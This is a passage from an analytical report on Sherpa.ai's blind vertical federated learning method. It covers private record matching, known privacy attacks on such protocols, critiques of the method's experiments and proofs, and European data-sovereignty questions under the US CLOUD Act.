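Sun and colleagues solve this by training on the union, meaning everyone who is a customer of either company. Suppose the bank has 10,000 customers, the insurer has 6,000, and 3,000 people are customers of both. The union then has 13,000 entries. The companies code and shuffle their lists several times and merge the duplicates, so that neither can trace a code back to a person on the other's list. Each then learns the final codes of its own customers, so the bank knows which 10,000 entries are its own but not which of them the insurer also has.

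The insurer has no facts about 7,000 of the 13,000 people, and the bank has no outcomes for 3,000. Blank entries would reveal what the codes were meant to hide, so both companies fill them with filler data. The insurer copies the facts of a randomly chosen real customer. The bank enters the more common outcome, which is that the person paid.

When the researchers filled made-up entries with random numbers, a detector separated them from real ones with an AUC of 0.98. When they used copied facts, the AUC fell to 0.51, about the same as guessing. Made-up outcomes were slightly easier to detect than copied facts, with an AUC of 0.58.

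Hiding the overlap also reduces accuracy somewhat. In tests on about 45 million online advertising records, the model's AUC was 1.3% lower than with only complete, real records when each side had to invent half its data, and 5.1% lower when each side had to invent 95%. Training also takes longer, since the bank and insurer would process 13,000 entries to learn from 3,000 complete ones. The bank's filler suits only yes-or-no outcomes where one answer is much more common.

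*Sherpa.ai Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Entity Alignment without Intersection Disclosure for Noisy Identifiers* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Pighin and colleagues, 2026) extends the union approach to more than two organisations. If a telecoms company joined the bank and the insurer, the protocol would place every record in one shared index without revealing which companies had the same person. One variant needs identifiers to match exactly, while the other allows for spelling mistakes and differences in format. The researchers prove that the protocol is correct and private, and calculate how much communication and computation it needs.

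Misspelt names are a serious problem for coded lists because "Smith" and "Smyth" produce unrelated codes. One solution is to compare fragments of the names, such as pairs of letters. Smith contains sm, mi, it and th, and Smyth contains sm, my, yt and th, so they share two pairs out of four. A Bloom filter can store these fragments as a row of ones and zeros, without listing them. *Input privacy for vertical federated learning* (2024), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, presents Bloom filters as the main alternative to private set intersection.

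Looser matching finds more shared customers but sometimes joins the records of two different people, so the model learns from one person's debts and another's insurance claims as if they belonged to one person. *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution* (2017) concludes from a mathematical analysis that such errors need not do much harm if they are small and few.

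Other researchers had already worked on both of Sherpa.ai's extensions. *Peafowl*, by Gao, Deng and colleagues, describes a way to match records among several organisations while trying to avoid adding unnecessary records. *Federated Transformer* (2024) describes vertical training among many parties whose identifiers don't match exactly. Sherpa.ai's contribution is a single protocol that handles several parties and inexact names while keeping the overlap hidden.

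Organisations can also hide the overlap without training on the union. In *Bifrost* (2026), two companies learn only how many customers they share. A joined table of just those customers is split into two random-looking parts, and each company gets one. This needs no made-up records, but the companies have to train by secure computation on the two parts, which is slower than ordinary training. *IDCloak* (2025) proposes a secure join for more than two parties.

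### Finding the overlap by running the protocol twice

The usual proofs for these protocols cover what the companies learn from running them, whatever lists they put in, but don't rule out a company choosing its list to learn more. *Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple attack on protocols that produce a readable union. The bank splits its customers into lists A and B and runs the protocol with A alone. If a customer from B appears in the union, the bank knows that the insurer has that customer too. The bank then runs the protocol with B alone to find which customers in A the insurer also has. In the researchers' tests, the attack took at most about three seconds when the other party had a million entries.

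Sun and colleagues' union contains only codes, so the bank can't read the names in it. But each run reveals how many customers the companies share. If that number falls from 3,000 to 2,999 when the bank leaves out one person, the insurer must have that person too. Raguso and colleagues show that an attacker can find the whole overlap from the size of the union alone, though this takes many more runs.

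Sherpa.ai's shared index probably has the same weakness, since the organisations need to know how many entries it has before training on it. They could add fake customers to hide the exact count, as Sun and colleagues suggest, or limit the number of runs. The attack poses little risk if a bank and an insurer match their lists only once, but updating the match every week gives the bank many more chances to carry it out.

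### Standard vertical training, step by step

Once the companies have aligned their records, they can start training. Suppose the insurer's part of the model multiplies the number of missed premiums by a parameter w, which starts at 0.1. One customer has missed two, so the insurer sends 0.2 to the server. The bank's part of the model produces 0.3 for the same customer. The bank runs the server because it knows who defaulted. The server adds the two numbers and gets a predicted risk of 0.5. The customer defaulted, so the correct answer is 1 and the squared error is 0.25.

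Neither side can calculate the gradient for w alone. The insurer doesn't know whether the customer defaulted, and the server doesn't know how many premiums the customer missed. They can do it together because the gradient is a product of two parts:

(change in error per unit of w) = (change in error per unit of output) × (change in output per unit of w)

The server calculates the first part, 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, and sends it to the insurer. The insurer knows the second part, 2, and multiplies the two to get −2. It then adjusts w as in ordinary training. In practice, each company's part of the model is usually a neural network that sends several numbers per customer, and the server uses its own network to combine them.

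Every batch of customers needs one message up from each node and one back down. *The Sherpa.ai Blind Vertical Federated Learning Paradigm* gives the minimum number:

messages ≥ 2 × batches per epoch × nodes × epochs

Training for ten epochs on 3,000 shared customers, in batches of 100 and with two nodes, would take 2 × 30 × 2 × 10 = 1,200 messages. Half would never leave the bank, because its own node and the server are both there.

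The gradients can also reveal the outcomes. In the example, as long as the prediction is between 0 and 1, the number the server returns is negative for every customer who defaulted and positive for every customer who paid, so the insurer can work out the bank's confidential records from the sign. The pattern is less obvious in larger models, but Sherpa.ai's researchers cite work by Fu and colleagues (2022) on such attacks, known as label inference, as a reason to replace the standard method.

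### Sherpa.ai's blind method

The company's alternative removes the exchange of outputs and gradients during training. It has four steps:

1. The server replaces each outcome with a disguised label, which the researchers call a synthetic label. For example, it might turn each default into 1.3 or 4.0 at random, and each payment into −0.7 or 2.2. It sends each node one disguised label per customer, using a different set of disguises for each node.
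2. Each node trains its own model to predict the disguised labels from its own data. It has no contact with the server or the other nodes during this step.
3. Each node runs its finished model on all the training records and sends the outputs to the server.
4. The server combines the outputs for each customer and trains a final model to predict the real outcomes from them.

Each node receives one message and sends one, so the total is twice the number of nodes. The method changes only the training, so the bank still needs the insurer's help with every new prediction.

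Because no gradients pass through the nodes' models, each node can use a model that standard neural-network training can't handle, such as a random forest. But the insurer never learns which of its facts would be useful in combination with the bank's. Suppose a cancelled policy is a bad sign for people with large debts but a good sign for people with none. In the insurer's data alone, the two effects could cancel out, and its model would learn to ignore cancelled policies. In standard training, the server's gradients would reflect the customers' debts and could correct this.

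The researchers acknowledge a slight loss of accuracy but suggest a different cause. Disguising one outcome in several ways splits similar customers into artificial groups, which makes the node's task harder. Both effects may contribute.

### Handwritten digits in seven strips

The researchers first tested the method on images of handwritten digits, using 240,000 for training and 40,000 for testing. They cut each image into seven vertical strips and gave one strip to each of seven simulated nodes. The server had the labels. They ran each kind of training 20 times on one desktop computer and reported the average accuracy.

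| Training | Accuracy | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| One node alone | 0.31 | none |
| Pooled | 0.97 | none |
| Standard vertical | 0.96 | 19,698 |
| Blind | 0.95 | 14 |

The single-node score is low because one strip rarely shows enough of a digit to identify it. The researchers say they chose seven nodes to make the gap between single-node and pooled training large enough. The more useful comparison is between the federated methods, where blind training misclassified about 400 more of the 40,000 test images than standard training did, or roughly a quarter more errors.

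### Fewer messages, but how much less data?

Sherpa.ai says communication falls by about 99%. This understates the drop in the number of messages, from 19,698 to 14, which is more than 99.9%. Some press coverage has treated the 99% figure as a cut in the amount of data sent, which is a different quantity. The blind method sends a few very large messages in place of many small ones.

In each epoch of standard training, every node sends its outputs for all records and receives an equally long list of gradients. In blind training, each node receives a disguised label for every record, as long as its output for that record, and sends its outputs only once. Blind training therefore transfers about as much data in total as one epoch of standard training on the same records. The saving is 50% if standard training takes two epochs and 90% if it takes ten, and it reaches 99% only at 100 epochs.

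The digit test was much shorter than that. By the researchers' formula, 19,698 messages among seven nodes means 19,698 ÷ 14 = 1,407 batches. One pass over 240,000 images in the stated batches of 128 would take 1,875 batches, so the standard model cannot have completed even one pass over the full training set. A total of 1,407 batches exactly matches one pass over 180,000 images or three passes over 60,000. With one pass, the two methods would have sent about the same amount of data. With three, the blind method would have sent about a third as much as the standard one.

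The short training also affects the accuracy comparison. More passes might have raised the standard model's score, whereas the blind nodes could train for any length of time without sending another message.

Sending fewer messages mainly saves waiting time. If each exchange between the nodes and the server took a twentieth of a second, 1,407 exchanges would add about 70 seconds. On a satellite link with a delay of 0.6 seconds, they would add 14 minutes. The researchers recommend their method for satellite connections with little bandwidth, but on those connections the amount of data also matters. They also say that the method reduces computing time, costs and carbon emissions, but they report no measurements of these. In the language-model benchmark, by contrast, IA3 reduced the number of values sent.

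### Predicting credit-card defaults

The second test is closer to the case of the bank and the insurer. The researchers used 2005 records of 30,000 credit-card holders in Taiwan, 22% of whom defaulted the following month. Each record has 23 facts, such as age, credit limit, bills and repayments. The researchers gave ten of these facts to a simulated bank and the other 13 to a simulated insurer, and reserved a fifth of the records for testing.

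| Training | Model | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank alone | Stacked | 0.703 | 0.334 |
| Pooled | Stacked | 0.792 | 0.482 |
| Standard vertical | Neural network | 0.790 | 0.478 |
| Blind | Stacked | 0.790 | 0.476 |
| Blind | Neural network | 0.766 | 0.534 |

The stacked model combines a random forest, another kind of tree-based model and a neural network. With it, the blind method did as well as standard training and almost as well as pooling the data. When both methods used a neural network, the blind method ranked customers less well, with an AUC 0.024 lower. That gap is more than a quarter of standard training's lead over the bank alone. The blind method's F1-score was higher, but that score depends on the cut-off each model used.

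The freedom to use different models is therefore an advantage, but the researchers overstate it when they say that vertical training otherwise rules out models such as random forests. *Towards Active Participant Centric Vertical Federated Learning* (Irureta, Imaz and colleagues, 2024) lists several earlier methods for training tree-based models in this setting, including SecureBoost and Federated Forest.

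The split between the two companies is also unrealistic. All 23 facts came from a single financial institution, and the researchers assigned the credit limit and the repayment record for the latest three months to the insurer. The simulated bank therefore knew whether its customers had paid late from April to June but not from July to September. A real bank would know all of this about its own credit cards, so it could score about 0.79 without a partner. The test shows that the blind method can recombine the columns of a divided table, but it does not measure how much an insurer's own data would help a bank.

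The message counts again suggest that training was short. The researchers report 6,756 messages for the standard method and six for the blind one. Blind training with two nodes should need only four messages, so the researchers may have counted the server as a third node. Three-quarters of the 24,000 training records, or 18,000, belonged to customers of both companies. In batches of 32, those records make 563 batches, and 6,756 is 12 × 563. That fits three epochs with two nodes or two epochs with three, so the blind method would have cut the data sent by a half to two-thirds.

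The researchers call standard training infeasible in practice because it needs so much communication. But at a twentieth of a second per exchange, waiting for messages would have taken less than a minute and a half in this experiment. WeBank has also used vertical training commercially, working with an invoice agency. Larger models, more epochs and slow connections would make the blind method more attractive.

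### What the accuracy proof covers

*The Sherpa.ai Blind Vertical Federated Learning Paradigm* also includes a proof that the trained model can classify every training record correctly. The proof is for an idealised neural network that changes its input continuously instead of layer by layer and never turns two different inputs into the same output. If two customers differ in any recorded fact, at least one node will therefore send different numbers for them. The server's model can assign any chosen label to each distinct set of numbers, so it can fit all the outcomes.

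The same argument holds even if the nodes never train, so the theorem can't show that training on disguised labels helps. The researchers note that the argument applies to Light VFL, a simpler variant in which untrained nodes send their outputs to the server, which does all the learning.

The theorem also can't show that the model will work on new customers, because a model can fit its training data perfectly by memorising it. The theorem would still guarantee a perfect fit if someone shuffled the bank's records so that defaults fell on random people, leaving no pattern to learn. The evidence that the method works on new records comes from the two experiments.

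The proof also doesn't cover the method's best credit result, which came from a random forest. The proof assumes that different customers always produce different numbers, but a random forest sorts customers into groups and often gives many of them the same output.

### What "secure" means in the proof of privacy

A second theorem concerns whether a server can be used to work out a node's data from the node's outputs. The researchers define a node as secure if at least two different datasets could have produced the outputs that the server receives. They prove that every node in their idealised networks is secure in this sense, because the server doesn't have the parameters of the node's model, and a different model could have produced the same outputs from different data.

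This is a very weak definition. If the bank worked out the exact records of 9,999 of the insurer's customers, and everything about the last one except whether they were 34 or 35, two datasets would still fit, so the insurer would count as secure. The definition also ignores probability, so the insurer would count as secure even if one dataset were a million times more plausible than the other.

It also leaves out what the bank already knows. If the insurer's model uses age, and the bank knows its own customers' ages, the bank can study how the outputs vary with age. If it knows any other fact about enough customers, it could train a model to estimate that fact for the rest. The blind method gives the server fewer chances to infer such facts than standard training, in which the server sees new outputs for the same customers in every epoch, but one set of good outputs may be enough.

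*BlindFL* (2022), which is unrelated despite its name, uses a stricter test common in cryptography. Its proofs describe a program that imitates the messages one company receives, without access to the other company's private data. If nobody can tell the imitation from the real messages, the real ones reveal nothing the company wasn't supposed to learn. The guarantee applies to companies that follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it. Differential privacy is also a stronger standard than Sherpa.ai's.

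Sherpa.ai's researchers argue that nodes are safe from each other because all their messages go through the server. That argument relies on the same theorem, and it is much weaker if the bank runs both the server and a node.

### What the disguised labels reveal

The disguises are meant to hide the bank's outcomes from the insurer. How well they work depends partly on Q, the number of disguises for each outcome. If Q is 1, the insurer sees only two values, and the researchers warn that knowing the outcome of one customer in each group would then reveal everybody's. With the Taiwanese data, the insurer could guess, without knowing any customer's outcome, that the value attached to 78% of customers means "paid".

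If Q is 10, there are 20 groups, and the insurer would need to know someone in each. But the size of a group can reveal which outcome it represents. If the server picks each disguise with equal probability, about 400 of the 18,000 shared customers will have each of the ten disguises that mean "default", and about 1,400 will have each of the ten that mean "paid". The server could avoid this by using more disguises for the more common outcome.

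The researchers propose giving every customer a different disguised label, which they say would fully neutralise attacks that use known outcomes. This would stop the insurer from looking for identical values, but if the labels still form clusters, the insurer can use those in the same way.

No disguise can remove the risk entirely and still leave the labels useful for training. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the average disguised label for customers with similar facts. If the disguised labels for defaulters and for everyone else had the same average, the model would learn to predict that average for everyone, so training helps only when the averages differ. An insurer that knows enough true outcomes, perhaps from bankruptcies or customers who also stopped paying their premiums, can estimate both averages and use them to guess other customers' outcomes better than chance.

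The insurer also keeps the model it trained. Once the insurer knows which of the model's outputs tend to go with defaults, it can estimate the credit risk of all its customers, including those who have never used the bank. The bank might be happy to share that knowledge, but it should decide before training starts.

Increasing Q makes labels harder to decode, but the researchers acknowledge it may also slow training or make the results less stable. They don't report the value of Q used in either experiment, so a bank can't tell how well the labels were protected when the model reached the reported accuracy. Disguised labels may still protect outcomes better than standard training with no safeguards, where the sign of a gradient can be enough to identify a defaulter.

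### Other ways to train with one exchange, or with encryption

A year before Sherpa.ai, Irureta and colleagues published a method that also reduces vertical training to a single exchange. Each partner trains an autoencoder, a network that turns a record into a list of numbers from which it can rebuild the original. The partners send those numbers to the bank once. The bank combines them with its own and trains another network to imitate the combined result from the bank's data alone.

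This has two advantages over the blind method. The bank doesn't send any labels, even disguised ones. The bank can also assess new customers, including people the insurer has never dealt with, without contacting the insurer.

Irureta and colleagues tested their method on the same Taiwanese records but divided the facts differently. For the comparison with standard training below, they used only customers shared by both companies and left out the final imitation step.

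| Shared customers | Standard: rounds and data | One exchange: data | Standard F1 | One-exchange F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,590 rounds, 208 MB | 9.7 MB | 0.389 | 0.412 |
| 7,500 | 902 rounds, 121 MB | 7.2 MB | 0.407 | 0.322 |
| 5,000 | 590 rounds, 77 MB | 4.6 MB | 0.401 | 0.408 |
| 2,500 | 442 rounds, 57 MB | 2.1 MB | 0.187 | 0.314 |

With 10,000 customers, the number of rounds fell by a factor of 1,590, but the amount of data fell by a factor of only 21. The researchers reported both figures; Sherpa.ai's message count alone does not show this difference. The accuracy results are less clear. The one-exchange method scored higher in three of the four comparisons, but each test used only 500 customers, and the scores vary too much to show which method is better. On hospital records with 10,000 shared patients, standard training scored clearly higher, at 0.826 compared with 0.745.

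Their privacy argument has a similar weakness to Sherpa.ai's. They reason that the numbers are safe to share because infinitely many different networks could have produced them. But an autoencoder learns to preserve the information in each record, and the data sent works out at 256 numbers per customer to describe at most 18 facts. A bank that knew some of the original records could try to learn how to rebuild the rest.

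Cryptographic methods keep the repeated exchanges of standard training but hide their contents. *MUSE-VFL* (Tjuawinata, Fraboni and colleagues, 2025) starts from a system that splits outputs and gradients into random-looking shares, so that no single party can read them. This makes training much slower. Adding homomorphic encryption reduced training time by 30% to 35% on a local network and by 32% to 50% over longer distances. Those savings are relative to the original secure system, not to unprotected training.

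*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* divides the aggregator's work among several servers, which use secure computation to combine the nodes' contributions. It also adds differential privacy to the finished model. To reduce the overhead, the servers do only part of the training under secure computation and leave the rest to the nodes. A bank and an insurer with a fast connection and one model to train may do better to use their resources on this extra computation than on avoiding a few thousand messages.

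## Data sovereignty, the American investor and rival approaches

Even after a bank and an insurer agree on how to match their customers and protect their updates, they still have to decide whose software to run, where to run it, and which governments could demand what it holds. Sherpa.ai offers its platform as an answer. Uribe-Etxebarria told Tech.eu that it lets companies and governments use AI "without giving up control, privacy and sovereignty over their data". The Next Web found it odd that the company's pitch relies on European worries about foreign control when its new investor is American.

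Whether that is a real problem depends on what "sovereignty" means, because the word covers where the data is, how the system is operated and which law applies to both.

### Location, operation and law

Federated learning helps most with data location, because the records stay on the machines where their owner already keeps them. But many organisations rent those machines from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. If a bank's records are in an Amazon account, its node will probably run there too, and the records will remain on an American company's servers. The updates and the finished model also move between machines, and IMY's finding on the two Swedish health-care providers shows that a regulator may treat sharing a model as disclosing personal data.

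Someone also has to write the node software, run the aggregator and send out new versions. The node software must read the records to train on them, so a faulty or malicious version could send copies elsewhere. A bank can inspect the code, test each new version before installing it, and block any outgoing message larger than an update should be. The training method doesn't provide these safeguards, so the bank has to arrange them through its contract and its own security staff.

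Whoever controls the software may also be able to switch it off. Lazarus (2026) reports in *Valarian raises $50 million to help governments and enterprises escape America’s cloud* that the Trump administration cut off access abroad to Anthropic's AI models in 2026. Horizontal federated learning gives some protection against such a cutoff, since every node gets a complete copy of the model and can keep using it if the licence allows. Vertical federated learning gives less, because the other partners must take part in every new prediction.

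Federated learning can't change which courts can order a company to hand over data, but it can reduce what the company has to hand over. Suppose a Spanish bank runs its node in its own data centre, and Sherpa.ai runs the aggregator on a server rented from Amazon. An American order to Amazon might produce the updates and the shared model, but not the bank's customer records. If the bank's node were also on Amazon's servers, the order might produce those records too.

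### What the CLOUD Act reaches

The American law that comes up most often in these debates is the CLOUD (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data) Act of March 2018. It followed a dispute over a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that the warrant did not cover the emails, and Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could decide the case. Under section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a provider must now disclose customers' communications and other records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States.

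The section applies only to providers of communication services and to companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) lists email, mobile-phone, social-media and cloud-storage companies as examples, and excludes companies that merely have dealings with the internet. If Sherpa.ai runs an aggregator for its customers, it might count as a provider of processing. If it only licenses software that a hospital installs on its own machines, it probably has none of the hospital's data to disclose.

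A US court must also have jurisdiction over the company. According to the Justice Department, this depends on how far the company has directed its business towards the United States, and it can apply to companies without American headquarters or owners. In a guide for the Cross-Border Data Forum, Swire and Daskal conclude that a European company operating exclusively outside the United States is not subject to US jurisdiction.

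Sherpa.ai has a contract with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Universität zu Köln's *Rechtsgutachten zur US-Rechtslage*, a legal opinion for the German Interior Ministry, concludes that a European company with a branch in the United States should expect American courts to claim jurisdiction over it. A cloud provider's services to American customers may also be enough, if the case concerns those services. The NIH contract could therefore bring Sherpa.ai's American work under American jurisdiction without automatically exposing a Spanish bank's data. Under the CLOUD Act, the company's American customer probably matters more than its American investor.

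The opinion dates from March 2025 and, according to datenrecht.ch, became public through a freedom-of-information request. Its author wrote for a government worried about American access, while the Justice Department uses the power and has an interest in presenting it as modest. It is reassuring that both still treat jurisdiction plus control of the data as the main test.

Investigators also need the right legal order, which for the contents of communications means convincing an independent judge that a specific crime probably took place and that the account contains evidence of it. Swire and Daskal add that the Act applies only to criminal investigations, not to intelligence work or civil lawsuits.

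A European bank with an American branch could face an American demand for records held outside the United States, even if it used only European suppliers. *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) describes a drugs investigation in the 1980s in which American investigators subpoenaed the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records from its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The courts upheld the demand.

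Countries other than the United States also claim authority to compel companies to produce data stored abroad, and the Justice Department names Spain as one of them. If a German hospital chose a Spanish supplier to avoid American orders, the supplier might still have to comply with orders from Spain.

Europeans lack a straightforward way to object. The CLOUD Act lets a provider challenge an order that would break another country's law, but only if that country has signed an agreement with the United States. By the time of the Cologne opinion, only Britain and Australia had done so. Swire and Daskal point out that companies elsewhere can still ask a court to weigh the conflict between the two countries' laws, though they may not win. In a 1968 case that the opinion discusses, a court ordered an American bank to produce records from Germany even though the bank might face a civil claim there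 for doing so.

### Does Forgepoint's shareholding matter?

Forgepoint's shares in Sherpa.ai would matter if they let Forgepoint obtain the company's data, because American authorities could then demand it from Forgepoint. A venture firm is not a cloud or communications provider, so section 2713 would not normally apply to it. But prosecutors could use an ordinary subpoena, and courts apply a similar test of control to subpoenas.

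Hemmings and colleagues studied how courts apply that test. They distinguish legal control, such as the right to give a subsidiary orders, from day-to-day control, such as routinely handling the data. A parent company would almost certainly control data held by a wholly owned subsidiary. For smaller stakes, they borrow two thresholds from American banking law, which treats 25% of the votes as control and presumes that a holder of less than 5% lacks it. These thresholds are an analogy, and no court has to follow them. The researchers think 25% may be too low if a majority owner objects.

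Forgepoint hasn't disclosed its stake, but the size of the round limits it. If Forgepoint had invested the whole $18 million, it would have bought at least 25% only if the company was worth $72 million or less after the investment. Four other investors also took part, so the valuation would have to be lower still for Forgepoint to have bought that much. If it invested $5 million, the bottom of its usual range, it would own less than 5% at any valuation above $100 million. These calculations assume that Forgepoint bought only new shares.

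Access to a company's data can matter more than owning its shares. In one of Hemmings and colleagues' examples, a British company hires an American one to manage its personnel records. The American company owns no part of its client but routinely handles the records, which may be enough to give it control of them. A court would be far less likely to find that it controlled a second database that its contract let it open but that it had never used. Sherpa.ai's customers should therefore ask whether anyone in the United States, such as a support engineer or a cloud company, can open their data.

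Forgepoint Capital runs its international arm from London, and Spain's Banco Santander agreed to put up to €300 million into that arm's management company, Forgepoint's third fund and joint investments, according to Preqin's *Cybersecurity VC Forgepoint opens in Europe to address late stage funding*. If the Sherpa.ai investment came through the international arm, some of the American investor's money may have come from Spain.

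Section 2713 makes no exception for companies that a European state partly owns, so SETT's stake doesn't offset Forgepoint's. A state shareholder could help block a sale to a foreign buyer, but only if its votes or its agreement with the other investors give it that power.

The Cologne opinion is less reassuring about the separate powers of American intelligence agencies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them demand data about foreigners abroad from service providers without a warrant for each person. A secret court reviews only the general rules, once a year. Executive Order 12333 allows them to collect data outside the United States without the provider's help, including by exploiting security flaws. Good security protects against this kind of collection, whoever the shareholders are, and federated learning helps a little because it doesn't create a central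 store of records to steal.

### The case for American money and the case for caution

The argument for accepting American money is that Europe has too little capital for companies at this stage of growth. Forgepoint told Preqin that European cybersecurity companies face a particular shortage of funding for expansion and later rounds. Forgepoint has an obvious interest in this view, but the Spanish state also appears to be comfortable with the arrangement. Three weeks after the Sherpa.ai announcement, *Why We're Doubling Down on Multiverse Computing* (Henault, 2026) announced that Forgepoint's international arm was co-leading a €500 million round for Multiverse with BNP Paribas and Bullhound Capital, and SETT took part again. An American investor may also help a Spanish company find American customers, although each new American customer strengthens the case for American jurisdiction over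 the company.

The main reason for caution is that venture funds eventually sell their shares, and the buyer may be a large American company. If such a company bought all of Sherpa.ai, it would almost certainly control the data of its new wholly owned subsidiary, according to Hemmings and colleagues. The Cologne opinion also concludes that American courts could order a parent company to make its foreign subsidiary hand over data.

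A hospital signing a five-year contract can prepare for this by asking for the right to leave if the company changes hands and the right to keep running the installed software. The hospitals can also run the aggregator themselves, or choose a European company to run it, so that a new owner of Sherpa.ai would not acquire their updates. Terms like these would give a hospital more control over its data than removing a minority shareholder would.

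### What else a hospital or bank could buy

**Confidential computing** uses trusted hardware to process the records themselves, as well as to protect model updates. OPAQUE (2026), a San Francisco company that sells it, raised $24 million in February 2026 at a valuation of about $300 million. Its investors include Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. The company says its platform produces cryptographic proof that the data stayed private during processing and that the program using the data followed the agreed rules.

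In principle, hospitals could send encrypted records to such a system and train a model on all of them together. This would avoid the loss of accuracy that federated averaging can cause, but the records would leave the hospitals, which would need legal permission to send them. OPAQUE lists confidential training among the areas it is still expanding into, so a buyer would need to check how much of it is ready.

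OPAQUE's American base matters less if the company can't read its customers' data. The Justice Department says the CLOUD Act gives investigators no new power to make providers decrypt data. According to the Cologne opinion, a provider without the keys would probably have no duty to disclose the data, but American courts might penalise a company for locking itself out of evidence it should have preserved. A hospital that uses any American cloud is still safer if it holds the keys itself.

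**A control layer** limits what an existing cloud can do with an organisation's data. Valarian, a London company, raised $50 million in July 2026 for software called ACRA, which encloses AI programs and controls which data leave, who can use them and when. Customers can stay on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud and avoid a difficult move. But an American company still holds the data, so the protection depends on whether that company can read them.

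Valarian's co-founder Max Buchan told Lazarus that sovereignty has to be the infrastructure itself, not a setting inside someone else's. That is hard to reconcile with Valarian's product, which can run on Amazon's servers. Valarian also faces much the same ownership question as Sherpa.ai, because the American venture firm NEA led its funding round.

*Aachen's amber raised €7mn to sell AI sovereignty to the Mittelstand* (Dina, 2026) reports that amber, a German company, raised €7 million in August 2026 for a data layer that organises a company's emails, documents and business systems so that a language model can use them. Ventech and the venture arm of a German state-owned bank led the round. Amber claims to cut the cost of using language models by up to 60%, but nobody has audited that figure.

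According to amber, it falls outside the CLOUD Act because it uses German cloud servers and has no American shareholders. It may well be outside the Act, but its servers and customers matter more than its shareholders. A company with only European owners might still be covered if it had many American customers, and an American-owned company could be out of reach if it did no American business. amber (2026) plans to expand across Europe, starting with the Benelux countries, so it should have few American contacts. Its customers should also ask who runs the language model that receives their text after amber has organised it. If an American company does, the text may come within reach of American authorities.

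**Other federated-learning companies** compete with Sherpa.ai more directly. Apheris, in Berlin, offers statistical analyses as well as model training. Greenberg Traurig (2025), a law firm that advised on the deal, announced that Apheris had raised $8.25 million in January 2025, bringing its total to $20.8 million. OTB Ventures, which invests across Europe, led the round with eCAPITAL. So a federated-learning company can raise money without an American lead investor, although this round was less than half the size of Sherpa.ai's. Hospitals with enough technical staff can use free software such as Flower, the framework behind the FlowerTune benchmark, and pay for people and hardware instead of a licence.

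The table compares what each approach asks of a buyer. The levels of effort are rough judgements based on how the products work.

| Approach | What the buyer has to trust | Effort | When it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning (Sherpa.ai, Apheris) | The node software, whoever runs the aggregator, and the other participants | High: every site needs a machine, staff, matching data formats and legal approval | Several owners want one model but can't pool their records |
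| Confidential computing (OPAQUE) | The processor's maker, the program inside and whoever holds the keys | Medium: one central system, but the owners have to move encrypted records | Owners may lawfully move their records but don't trust the machine's operator |
| Control layer (Valarian) | Valarian's software, and the cloud company if it can read the data | Medium: staff have to set rules for each program and user | One organisation wants to keep its present cloud but limit what leaves it |
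| European data layer (amber) | amber, its cloud host and the company that runs the language model | Low to medium: staff connect existing systems and set access rights | One company wants AI to search and use its own documents |

Valarian and amber mainly help one organisation control its own data. Neither would have given the collagen researchers data from more patients to train on. The realistic options for that are federated learning and confidential computing.

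### The European Health Data Space

European hospitals may soon have a public alternative in the European Health Data Space, an EU system for sharing health records for treatment and research. The regulation that created it came into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on research apply only from March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, including genetic data, from March 2031. The European Commission has until March 2027 to set the technical requirements for the computer systems that researchers will use.

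Under the regulation, a researcher applies to a national body for a permit. If the body grants it, the body collects the necessary records from the hospitals and makes them available in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that the researcher can work in but can't copy personal data out of. Patients can opt out. The regulation also bans some uses, such as deciding whether to refuse someone insurance or credit, so the bank and insurer in the earlier example could not use the records to screen customers.

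Within one country, this competes with federated learning. A researcher could train on records from many hospitals in one place, without having to average models or deal with drift between nodes, and the hospitals would not have to run any training software. That would make it harder for Sherpa.ai to sell its platform for national research projects. The platform could still be useful to hospitals that want to train on today's records before 2029 or keep improving a model as new patients arrive.

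The two approaches could work together across borders. If France and Italy each kept their patients' records in a national environment, each environment could act as a node and send out only model updates. But only non-personal data may leave these environments. This raises IMY's question again, because an update that could reveal something about a patient might have to stay inside. Differential privacy or a convincing set of attack tests could help a researcher get an update approved.

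The collagen team hopes to expand into France, Italy and Japan. The French and Italian records could eventually be available through the European system, but the team would still need federated learning for the American, British and Japanese records unless those countries arranged to join.

A publicly run environment doesn't settle whose law applies either. France's national health-data platform started on Microsoft's cloud, and possible American access to the data was disputed for years. A national body that rents servers from an American company faces the same questions about encryption keys and control as a hospital that does so.
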